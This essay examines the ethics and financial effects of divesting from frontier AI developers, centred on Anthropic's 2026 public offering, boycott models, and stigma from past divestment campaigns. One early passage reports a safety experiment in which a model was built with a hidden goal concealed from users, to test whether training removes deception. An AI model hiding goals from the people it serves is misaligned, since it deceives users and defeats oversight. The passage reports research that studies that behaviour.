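# Divesting from frontier AI companies: the ethics of investing in developers that do both safety and capabilities work

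## What does it mean to invest in, or divest from, a frontier AI company?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Divestment means selling a holding in a company, or adopting a rule against owning it, for moral or political reasons. Campaigners have urged it against tobacco firms, arms makers and oil companies. Frontier AI is an unusual target because the leaders of several of these companies say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and the same companies employ many of the researchers trying to prevent one. An investor who shares the worry has to decide whether to own a company that says it is both contributing to the danger and working to reduce it.

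Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the general public in its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Nearly a third of its prospectus, the document a company must publish before such a sale, deals with risks. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

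The page count is weak evidence by itself, because long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter pointed out to CBS, and they help protect a company in court. Statements that executives make without being required to by securities law are better evidence. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the call for a slowdown. Ten days later, Anthropic released what it called its most powerful model yet, as Reuters noted in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, published in The Straits Times.

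### Capabilities work, safety research and the race

Capabilities work is the research, engineering and computing that make AI systems able to do more, such as training a larger model or teaching one to write software for hours without help. Safety research is meant to make AI systems controllable, understandable and unlikely to cause serious harm.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) describes an early example of safety research. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was building a version of Claude with one goal visible to users and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether the standard training method, in which human ratings steer the model, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned him not to assume the answer, since ordinary training might wipe out naive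 deception. The experiment requires a model good enough to deceive. Anthropic gives a similar reason for working at the frontier, arguing that to lead on safety it has to build advanced models as well as produce theory and white papers.

Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The figure is self-reported and covers only one week. It also measures only one input, and a safety team may need many people but few chips. Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, so outsiders cannot make a much better estimate.

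A race is competition in which each developer moves faster or more riskily than it would if its rivals held back. Developers in a race can all prefer a slower pace and still refuse to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's prospectus as describing such a race. He says Anthropic will voluntarily admit outside evaluators but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. He also says that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

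On the eve of Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories, who included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, questioned the company's changes to its safety policy, Mint reported. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. On listing day, Amodei responded to the general charge by promising to take "as long as is necessary" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*) over training and releasing new systems, which leaves the company to judge what is necessary.

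### Who gets the money

Whether an investor's money reaches the company depends on who sells the share. In the primary market, the company sells new shares and receives the money. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares with one another, and the company receives nothing. The five common ways to acquire a stake in a frontier developer differ in whether the company receives the money, what voting rights the investor gets, and how easily the investor can exit.

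| Route | Who receives the money | Can the holder vote? | Can the holder sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding round | The developer, if the shares are new | By negotiation | With difficulty, until the company lists or arranges a sale |
| Employee equity | Nobody; staff pay with their work | Depends on the class of share | After earning the shares, and usually only once a market exists |
| Listed shares | The developer at the offering, other investors afterwards | Usually, though founders may hold more votes | Any trading day |
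| Shares in a parent or backer | Usually another investor | In the parent or backer only | Any trading day |
| Funds | Usually the investors from whom the fund buys | The fund's manager votes | The fund as a whole, not one company in it |

Most of the industry's funding so far has come from private rounds, in which a company agrees a price with a small number of investors. US law largely reserves such deals for institutions and the wealthy. Anthropic (2026) reported raising $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Its private backers include the venture firms Menlo Ventures and Sequoia Capital, Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, and individuals such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI still raises money privately. Press reports valued it at $1.25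 trillion in a November 2026 round, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) forecast a listing in 2027 at the earliest.

Employees get shares as part of their pay instead of buying them, and they earn the shares over several years (the shares "vest"). This saves the company cash and gives employees a reason to stay. Hill, a firm that tracks private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's staff, or 96%, held shares worth more than $1 million at the offer price, according to CNN and TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). Hill's chief executive thought the rising value had certainly kept people from leaving.

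Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, before all his shares had vested, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He kept his OpenAI shares. In November he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. Days later, after being ridiculed online, he pledged to give their full value to AI safety organisations. This account comes from an AFP report in The Standard (2026).

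### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's offering involved both markets. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. First-day reports put the sum raised at $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to buy more shares, and by the close of the offering on 20 November, Anthropic reported sales of 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion before fees. About $91.6 billion of this went to the company, and close to $2 billion went to existing holders who sold 23.6 million shares. In a separate private sale at the same price, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC together bought another $26.0 billion of new non-voting shares.

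Most people who wanted the stock could not get it at the offer price of $83. Small investors received 15% of the shares, and about half of the institutions that applied received none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Investors who missed out had to buy on the exchange, where trading opened at $111.50, which was $28.50 above the offer price. Investors traded $86 billion of the shares that day, and that money went to the sellers, not to Anthropic.

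Newspapers reported several valuations of Anthropic because they counted different shares. *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, an AFP report published by Gulf News, valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including employees' options and restricted shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (The National, 2026) used the first day's close of $97.17, which gave about $1.75 trillion on the same basis, or $1.27 trillion counting only the shares then outstanding.

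The price has swung a good deal since. It dropped below $83 on 24 November, touched $73.85 the next day and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, as Reuters reported in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The sharpest rise, 15.9% in a day, came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to meet safety goals. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other causes on the same day, including rumours of strong revenue and the share's entry into the global MSCI indices, so that day's trading cannot show whether shareholders reward caution.

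Anthropic is the first frontier developer to list whose main business is AI models. Some reports called it the first frontier developer to list at all, but SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June and raised about $86 billion, and Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had been on the stock market for years.

People who buy Anthropic shares on the exchange get a vote, but a weak one. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each ordinary (Class A) share carries one vote, while a single special share, held by a company that the seven founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on an ordinary majority vote, even if they all agree. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic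 says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concluded that they have "zero voice", which is an overstatement because they do have votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This allows the board to lawfully choose safety over profit, but leaves the directors to decide how to balance the two.

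The Irish Times reported that Anthropic has indicated it will probably not sell more shares for the foreseeable future. If that holds, investors have largely lost the chance to withhold money from Anthropic by declining new shares, and most decisions about its stock will concern the secondary market. Investors whom OpenAI would accept can still withhold money from it this way.

### Parents, backers and funds

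Many people own part of a frontier developer without having chosen to. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have no shares of their own, so investors can only buy shares in the parent companies, which also include advertising businesses. Alphabet will also own 13.7% of Anthropic, and Amazon 14.7%, both in non-voting shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* used the price range before the final pricing to value these stakes at roughly 4% of Alphabet's market value and 5% of Amazon's. At those values, $1,000 of Alphabet stock included about $40 of Anthropic, along with a share of DeepMind, which Alphabet owns outright.

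Rival companies also have financial ties to each other. Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank are major backers of OpenAI, and Microsoft now owns Anthropic shares as well. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A SpaceX shareholder therefore profits from Anthropic's growth as well as from xAI's. An investor who sells shares in one developer and buys shares in another of these companies may change their exposure very little.

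People can also invest in a frontier AI company through a fund. An index fund buys whatever its index contains, in fixed proportions, and its manager votes the shares. Anthropic was due to join the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, after the close of trading on 11 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). From then on, savers in funds that track the index would own some of Anthropic unless they left those funds.

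### Ways of saying no

People use "divestment" to mean several different acts. The mildest is declining to buy shares. In a private round or an offering, this withholds money from the developer unless someone else buys the shares, and in Anthropic's case orders were about six times the supply. Declining to buy shares on an exchange doesn't directly withhold any money from the company.

When an investor sells a share, the buyer pays the seller, not the company. If the seller doesn't give a reason, the company may never learn that anyone had a moral objection, since all sales on an exchange look alike. A public statement of reasons gives employees, customers and lawmakers something to respond to, whether or not the sale affects the share price. Coxon publicly condemned the companies before he sold his OpenAI shares.

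An exclusion rule also binds later decisions, including those of people who have not yet joined the institution. The hard part is deciding which companies to cover. A rule against every company with a stake in a frontier developer would exclude Amazon and all seven buyers in Anthropic's private sale, which together make up a large part of the US technology sector. A rule that named only Anthropic and SpaceX would be easy to follow, but the investor could still own part of DeepMind through Alphabet.

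A threat to sell is different again, because the investor has to keep the shares for now. Writers on corporate conduct call leaving "exit" and staying to press for change "voice", and a conditional threat uses the prospect of exit to strengthen voice. The threat needs conditions that an outsider can check. "Publish every quarter the share of computing that goes to safety research" or "restore the commitment to pause" might qualify, but "take safety seriously" is too vague. The company must also believe that the investor would sell, and must care if that happened.

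### Three questions that investors merge

Arguments about all these choices tend to conflate three questions. One is whether the investor's choice has a counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if the investor acts and what would have happened otherwise. The answer may be quite different for a buyer in a private round than for someone who trades fifty shares on the Nasdaq.

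Another question is whether the company's net effect is good or bad, counting its safety research, its capabilities work and its influence on rivals. The answer does not depend on the investor. Someone who believes Anthropic makes the world safer may not help it by buying shares from another trader, and someone who believes OpenAI does harm may not hinder it by selling.

The third question is whether one may take part, or profit, whatever the answers to the other two. It concerns complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong mainly done by others. A shareholder does not answer it by saying that the company does valuable safety research or that somebody else would own the shares anyway. Coxon's phrase "blood money" is about complicity. He had already done the work for which OpenAI gave him the shares. His pledge to give away their value changes who ends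 up with the money, but it does not undo that work or settle whether OpenAI does more harm than good.

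## Does refusing or selling shares reduce the money a developer can spend?

An investor who sells shares on an exchange can affect the developer's budget only through the share price. If enough people sell, the price has to fall before others will buy. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for funding it. The company then drops the projects with the lowest expected returns, because they are no longer worth funding.

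The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that selling shares can change a company's conduct only by reducing the money it can spend. The new owners could press the company harder than the old ones did, but that is unlikely when the old owners sold because they cared about its conduct and the buyers were willing to overlook it.

Selling shares may not reduce a developer's budget, because each step between the sale and the budget can fail. Other investors may buy the shares at almost the old price. If the price does fall, the company loses no cash unless it was planning to issue shares, and it saves money if it is buying back its own. A company that does issue shares may issue a few more to raise the sum it wanted, which leaves its budget unchanged and its existing shareholders owning a slightly smaller part of the company.

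Even a real rise in the cost of capital may not change any of a developer's decisions. A developer that expects a data centre to return 25% a year will still build it if its cost of capital rises from 12% to 12.1%. Only projects that were barely worth doing at 12% might be dropped, and a developer that fears falling behind its rivals may go ahead with some of those too.

### A model of a boycott

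Berk and van Binsbergen's model divides stocks into "dirty" ones, which some investors refuse to hold, and "clean" ones. All investors like high average returns and dislike risk. When the objectors sell, the remaining investors have to hold all of the dirty stock, which is more than they would otherwise choose. They accept it only if it pays them a little extra. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) approximate the extra return as:

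**Change in the gap ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

The gap is the difference between the dirty and the clean companies' cost of capital. MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from stocks over safe assets, which historically has been about 6% a year. The other three inputs describe the boycott:

- V is the share of the stock market's value that the boycott targets. A larger target leaves the remaining investors with more unwanted stock.
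- γ (gamma) is the share of investors' wealth that takes part. The fraction γ/(1 − γ) compares the objectors' wealth with everyone else's.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns of the targeted stocks and the rest. If the two groups rise and fall together, investors will swap one for the other with little persuasion.

For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen classed US companies as clean if they were in FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. The other US companies made up 27% of the market, and their returns had a 0.93 correlation with the clean group's. About 2% of mutual fund money was in funds with social or environmental criteria. From these inputs, they estimated that the cost of capital would change by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that paid 10% for its capital would then pay at most 10.0044%.

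The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The first three rows are Berk and van Binsbergen's cases. The last three apply their formula to assumed figures for AI.

| Boycott | Wealth taking part | Share of market targeted | Correlation | Change in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Many more participants | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| Stocks that no socially conscious fund holds | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
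| Broad AI boycott, high correlation | 2% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Broad AI boycott, lower correlation | 2% | 40% | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| One developer | 2% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.18 |

AI companies' large weight in the market makes a boycott of the whole sector more powerful, since the remaining investors have to absorb more stock. Their high correlation with other companies makes it less powerful. A rule that excluded Anthropic but allowed Alphabet and Amazon would still let investors hold two companies that together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Excluding those companies too, along with the chipmakers, would increase the share of the market being boycotted and probably lower its correlation with the rest. It would also leave the boycotting investors with much less diversified portfolios.

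The estimate of 0.18 basis points for a single developer needs correcting because the short formula assumes that the targeted stocks are about as volatile as the market. That is reasonable for hundreds of companies together but not for one newly listed AI company. The full formula multiplies the result by the ratio of the developer's variance to the market's. If the developer's returns are three times as volatile as the market's, that ratio is nine and the effect rises to about 1.7 basis points, which is still small. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that objectors would need to hold more than 80% of the market's wealth to have a significant effect.

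"The Impact of Impact Investing" also used quarterly returns from 2002 to 2021 to test whether a company's share price changed when it joined or left the FTSE4Good index. The estimated gain from joining was only 0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. I would not put much weight on this test, because so little money followed the index. Its largest tracking fund held $12 billion in 2021, in a US market worth about $50 trillion. Even if every dollar the fund spent on a stock had raised that company's value by two dollars, the price would have risen by only about 0.05%.

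### How easily do other investors step in?

The model's small numbers depend on other investors readily trading one stock for another. Economists measure this willingness as elasticity, the percentage by which investors change the amount of a stock they want to hold when its price changes by 1%. *Asset Demand Systems in Macro-Finance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2021) reports that a standard pricing model implies an elasticity above 5,000 for a single stock. Investors would then take up an extra 1% of a company's shares for a discount of less than 0.0002%. The paper's own estimate for the typical US stock is 0.4, so the price would have to fall by 2.5% for investors to take up the same 1%.

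This estimate comes from the rules that limit what institutions may own. These rules differ between institutions, so some stocks have more potential buyers than others for reasons that have little to do with the companies' prospects. The median institution holds only about 70 stocks and rarely buys one it has not owned recently. A fund that cannot buy Anthropic shares, or has never considered them, will not start buying when the price falls.

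*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) found an even stronger effect for the stock market as a whole. Every dollar that moves from bonds into stocks raises the market's total value by about five dollars. That multiple doesn't apply to someone who sells Anthropic and buys another stock, since their money stays in the stock market. For individual stocks, Gabaix and Koijen put recent estimates of elasticity at around 1, which would mean that selling $1 of a company's shares lowers its value by about $1. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) describes this as a long-run effect.

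Van Binsbergen now disputes the whole method. In *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (2026), he and his coauthors, David and Opp, point out that people buy shares partly for their resale value. Suppose a central bank promises to keep an asset's price 1% higher for a year. Investors have no reason to sell at once, because they can get the higher price next month too. An economist who saw that their holdings had not changed would conclude that they ignored prices, even if they were ready to sell heavily just before the support ended. Van Binsbergen and his coauthors say such errors throw the usual estimates off by orders of magnitude.

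In a discussion of the paper, Chaudhry (2026) agrees that the estimates do not measure how investors respond to a brief price change, but he thinks lasting changes are what matter for most practical questions. In his example, customers stock up on breakfast cereal if a shop cuts the price by 10% for one day, but buy only a little more if the cut is permanent. In the research he summarises, buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 2%.

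I think Chaudhry's point is more relevant to divestment, at least when an institution adopts a permanent rule. Van Binsbergen and colleagues themselves accept that a permanent intervention could plausibly have a multiple of around 2 or more. However, they are discussing the whole market, and a single stock has closer substitutes. An individual who sells today and might buy again next year is more like the shop with the one-day discount.

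The effect of a boycott on Anthropic's offering would have depended heavily on which side of this dispute is right. Suppose investors with 2% of all stock market wealth had permanently refused its shares. The change in price is the change in the cost of capital multiplied by the stock's duration, roughly the average number of years a shareholder waits for the company's cash. With an assumed duration of 25 years, the boycott model implies a price between 0.05% and 0.4% lower, depending on how volatile the stock is. Anthropic would then have raised between about $40 million and $380 million less than the $91.6 billion it did raise. If elasticity is between 0.4 and 1, the price would have been 2% to 5% lower and the loss between $1.8 billion and $4.6 billion. So even the economists who think boycotts move prices most would expect Anthropic to have raised at least 95% of the money. Two per cent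 of the US stock market was about $1 trillion in 2021, far more than any campaign over AI could mobilise today.

Research on companies that investors have shunned for longer is also divided. *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers, 2014) found that "sin stocks" pay an extra return, or boycott premium, that is large enough to matter and spreads to companies outside the boycott. But this premium makes the owners of shunned stocks richer faster. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* (Davies and Van Wesep, 2015) argues that objectors end up with a shrinking share of wealth, and that their effect on prices fades.

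### Christiano's argument about the first dollar

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued in *Analyzing divestment* that selling shares in a harmful company can be a cost-effective way to reduce its activities, and that the first dollar sold is especially effective. He thought an investor might give up less than $1 to cut the company's output by more than $5.

The argument starts with the cost to the seller. In a well-balanced portfolio, the expected return on the last dollar in each stock barely makes up for the risk it adds, so selling that dollar of stock costs almost nothing. The cost then grows with the square of the amount sold.

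For example, suppose an investor has a $500,000 portfolio with $10,000 in one developer, which is the right amount for them financially, and the stock's company-specific volatility is 40% a year. Based on Berk and van Binsbergen's figures for the reward investors want for bearing risk, selling the first $5,000 costs the investor the equivalent of about $11 a year, and selling the second $5,000 costs about $32 more. If the holding had been $50,000, selling all of it would have cost more than $1,000 a year.

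This helps explain why Christiano's verdict differs so much from Berk and van Binsbergen's. Both arguments depend on the remaining investors wanting a discount for taking on extra risk. Berk and van Binsbergen ask whether the total effect is large enough to change a company's decisions, and find that it isn't. Christiano asks how much effect the seller gets for each dollar sacrificed, so even a very small effect can be worthwhile if it costs the seller little enough.

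The bargain doesn't scale, though, because the cost rises faster than the effect. Christiano suggested funds that bet against harmful companies and buy similar harmless ones, which would let investors keep more of their diversification, but someone has to set up these funds and decide which companies belong on each side. It is hard to find a harmless company whose shares behave like a frontier developer's. Reducing one developer's output also does less good if its customers move to a rival that is no safer.

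### The boycott of South Africa

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known test of divestment. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined whether this pressure had reduced the value of the companies involved.

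The researchers ran an event study, which compares how prices moved around a piece of news with how they would normally have moved. According to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008), they examined ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, along with announcements that institutions were under pressure to sell or that companies were leaving South Africa. The events and announcements had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. One explanation they offered was that shares and operations had mostly passed to "more indifferent investors and countries".

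Their other explanation, that the companies did very little business in South Africa, applies poorly to AI. A bank could close its Johannesburg office without changing much, whereas Anthropic would become a very different company if it stopped building advanced models. Its investors would therefore have far more to fear if they expected political pressure to succeed. The explanation about indifferent buyers applies better, since plenty of people wanted Anthropic's shares.

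This method may also miss small effects. In a lecture reported by the Daily Bruin (2014), Welch said that even the US sanctions law of 1986, with its trade embargoes and limits on bank lending, had no statistically significant effect on the Johannesburg stock exchange. He took this as evidence that voluntary divestment, which is much weaker, could hardly have done more. But investors may have seen the sanctions coming and adjusted prices gradually, and ordinary price swings can hide a loss of 1% or 2%. The study is good evidence that divestment had no large financial effect, but it may have missed a small one. A student campaigner at the lecture replied that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one, which is a separate argument about stigma.

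### What one sale or one refusal is worth

Suppose someone sells $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1.3 trillion, which is about what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. If the sale lowers the company's value by $10,000 and the company then issues new shares equal to 5% of its equity, it raises about $500 less than the $65 billion it would otherwise have raised. If other buyers have restored the price by then, it loses almost nothing.

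Now suppose the same person declines to invest $1 million in a young developer. The developer loses the $1 million only if no other investor replaces it, so its expected loss is $1 million multiplied by the chance that none does.

| Decision | Assumption | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sell $10,000 of listed shares | Other buyers restore the price before the company issues shares | About $0 |
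| Sell $10,000 of listed shares | Value falls by a fifth of the sale (the boycott model, with a volatile stock) | $100 |
| Sell $10,000 of listed shares | Value falls by the full amount of the sale | $500 |
| Sell $10,000 of listed shares | Value falls by 2.5 times the sale (Koijen and Yogo's typical elasticity) | $1,250 |
| Refuse a $1 million cheque | 5% chance that nobody replaces it | $50,000 |
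| Refuse a $1 million cheque | 50% chance that nobody replaces it | $500,000 |

If there is a 5% chance that nobody replaces a private investor who refuses to invest, the refusal reduces the developer's funds by an expected five cents for each dollar withheld. That is the same as selling listed shares when the value falls by the full amount. Refusing has a larger effect than selling when replacement is much less certain. Another investor might also offer less or take three months to decide, and an early cheque from a respected backer can persuade others to join.

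All the figures for listed shares assume that the company issues shares soon. A contributor to the forum discussion *Ethical AI investments?* considered Microsoft, which had been buying back more shares than it issued. The contributor guessed that selling $300,000 of its stock might lower the price by one cent for a month, which would slightly raise the interest Microsoft paid on its debt and cut its spending on AI by about $500. That is 0.17 cents for each dollar sold, about a thirtieth of the five cents above. The contributor admitted that most of the inputs were guesses. The contributor also argued that a sale cannot cost a company more than the amount sold, because if buying $1,000 of its own shares made a company more than $1,000 richer, it would keep buying until this was no longer true.

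Berk and van Binsbergen expect refusing to invest in the primary market to achieve little when a project is likely to be profitable, because other investors are ready to fund it. They think money has more effect on projects that would lose money by ordinary financial standards, since those would not go ahead without a sympathetic backer. This is awkward for the first investors in AI companies, because if a laboratory looked like a poor investment at the time, the people who funded it out of idealism were harder to replace than the funds that wanted to invest later. Jaan Tallinn says that Anthropic would have found the money without him, and whether he is right depends on who else was willing to invest in that round.

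### What is different about frontier developers

Most large listed companies pay for their growth out of profits and rarely issue shares. Frontier developers have needed so much outside money that investors matter more to them. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and another $117.6 billion from new shares in November, counting the private sale to technology companies. The November shares equaled about a tenth of the company's market value, twice the 5% in the example above. Investors can no longer withhold that money, and people who sell Anthropic's stock now are unlikely to reduce its cash directly unless it changes its plans and sells more shares. OpenAI's eventual listing would be the next large opportunity for ordinary investors to decline new shares in a developer.

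A few refusals would make little difference to an offering like Anthropic's. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, so in theory the company could have lost five-sixths of those orders and still sold every share at $83. The true margin was smaller, because investors tend to order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. Even so, Anthropic sold its new shares for about $15.6 billion less than they would have brought at the first day's closing price. That is more than three times the largest loss estimated above for a boycott by 2% of the market.

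Suppliers and cloud companies are another reason to expect that investors who boycott will be replaced. Those that bought Anthropic's shares in the private sale can gain from what it spends with them as well as from its share price, so they may invest on terms that a pension fund would reject. If a boycott raised the return that other investors demanded, these companies might end up with more of the shares.

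Developers can also borrow. A low share price can make lenders more cautious, because it suggests that the company would struggle to raise money in an emergency, but this effect is weak for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. Someone who buys a developer's new bonds lends it money directly, so an exclusion rule that covers shares but not new bonds misses one of the few purchases that give the company cash.

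Developers depend less on selling shares as their revenue grows. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI research from advertising revenue without issuing new stock. Customers may affect a developer's cash more than small shareholders do. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gives the developer $240 a year, although the company spends part of that on running the service. If the developer issued 5% of its equity that year, an investor's sale of $10,000 in existing shares would have to lower the company's value by $4,800 to reduce the cash it raised by the same $240.

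The share price still matters to a developer that doesn't sell new shares for cash, because it pays its staff partly in stock. If the price falls, the company has to grant more shares to provide the same pay. The cost falls mainly on the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink. The developer has less money to spend only if the board decides to pay staff more in cash instead.

A boycott would do the most financial damage in a recession. Koijen and Yogo found that the same amount of selling moves prices more during recessions, when other investors are more cautious and have less freedom to buy. A developer might also be short of revenue then while still owing large sums for computing, as Anthropic could under its agreement with SpaceX, which runs into 2029. It would have to raise money when few investors wanted to provide it, and each one who refused would be much harder to replace than in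 November 2026.

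## Can divestment change a developer's conduct through reputation, recruitment and politics?

A campaign to sell a developer's shares can affect the developer even if the share price never moves. The reasons sellers give publicly may stigmatize the company, so that people think less of anyone who works for it, buys from it or defends it. Researchers may then turn down its job offers, and politicians may find it easier to vote for rules it opposes. Before selling, an investor can also offer to keep the shares if the company makes a particular change.

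### Stigma in earlier campaigns

In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) of the University of Oxford compared the new campaign against coal, oil and gas companies with older ones, including those against tobacco and apartheid. They expected the withdrawn money to matter little. Only about 80 of the more than 1,000 organisations and funds that might have sold most of their tobacco shares had ever done so. They thought stigma was the greater threat, because a company with a bad name can lose suppliers, recruits and customers, and governments can deny it contracts and licences.

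One review of divestment campaigns found that restrictive laws followed almost all of them. This is limited evidence that divestment caused the laws, because well-known campaigns usually belong to much larger political movements. Medical research and lawsuits, for example, would have hurt the tobacco industry even if no investor had sold shares. In 1998 the biggest US cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, after the states sued them over the cost of treating smokers. Divestment may have helped to bring about restrictive laws, but we can't tell how much from the order of events.

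*The Impact of Divestment Announcements on the Share Price of Fossil Fuel Stocks* (Dordi and Weber, 2019) found that shares in 200 companies with large fossil fuel reserves did unusually badly around prominent divestment announcements. Investors may have taken the announcements as a sign of political trouble ahead. But a fall in share prices over a few days doesn't show that any company drilled less.

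*Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman, 2019) examines public debate in about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. McKibben co-founded 350.org, the group that led the fossil fuel divestment campaign. Schifeling and Hoffman found that milder proposals, such as a carbon tax, gained attention as divestment became prominent. They call this a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. A call to sell every AI share might make compulsory safety testing look reasonable in the same way. But the United States never adopted a national carbon tax, despite the attention the proposal gained.

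### Do campaigns help regulation pass?

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether divestment deserves any of their time. Sceptics say investors are so keen on AI, and its products are selling so fast, that no plausible boycott would make the industry unprofitable. They would rather safety organisations worked on something that could noticeably reduce the risk.

Supporters reply that profit and popularity are matters of degree, and that the more profitable and popular an industry is, the harder legislators find it to regulate. They also think that an advocate who calls AI lethal while promoting AI investments looks confused, as a climate campaigner would if they sponsored a prize for the best steak cooked over coal. Owning the shares might also make a person reluctant to support a pause that would cost them money. The sceptics take this last point more seriously, but say that an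 investor can deal with it by limiting their exposure to a crash in AI stocks.

The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The sceptics' objection applies to a safety organisation that spends a year lobbying universities to sell, but hardly to an investor who declines to buy a stock, since that takes no campaign time. Prominent advocates probably benefit most from abstaining, because opponents could use any holdings against them.

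Criticism can also change a company's political behaviour without anyone selling shares. Before its listing, Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill that would have overridden some state laws. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it would revise that part to give states a larger role. The blogger Zvi argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this reply missed what was wrong with the bill. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei later answered another critic, Nathan Calvin, at length, citing costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model and supporting California's AI transparency law. In both cases, the critics made detailed complaints that the company could answer point by point.

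### Recruits and staff

Stigma can make labour more expensive. The economist Robert Frank asked students at Cornell University how much extra pay they would want for writing advertisements for Camel cigarettes instead of the American Cancer Society. The median answer in his *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996) was about $15,000 a year. Novak and Bilinski (2018) found in *Social Stigma and Executive Compensation* that executives at alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies do earn more than comparable executives elsewhere.

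Frontier developers can easily afford such a premium. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion at its listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are not spread evenly. Wealth also makes it easier to leave, so stigma may affect staff whose shares have vested more than new recruits.

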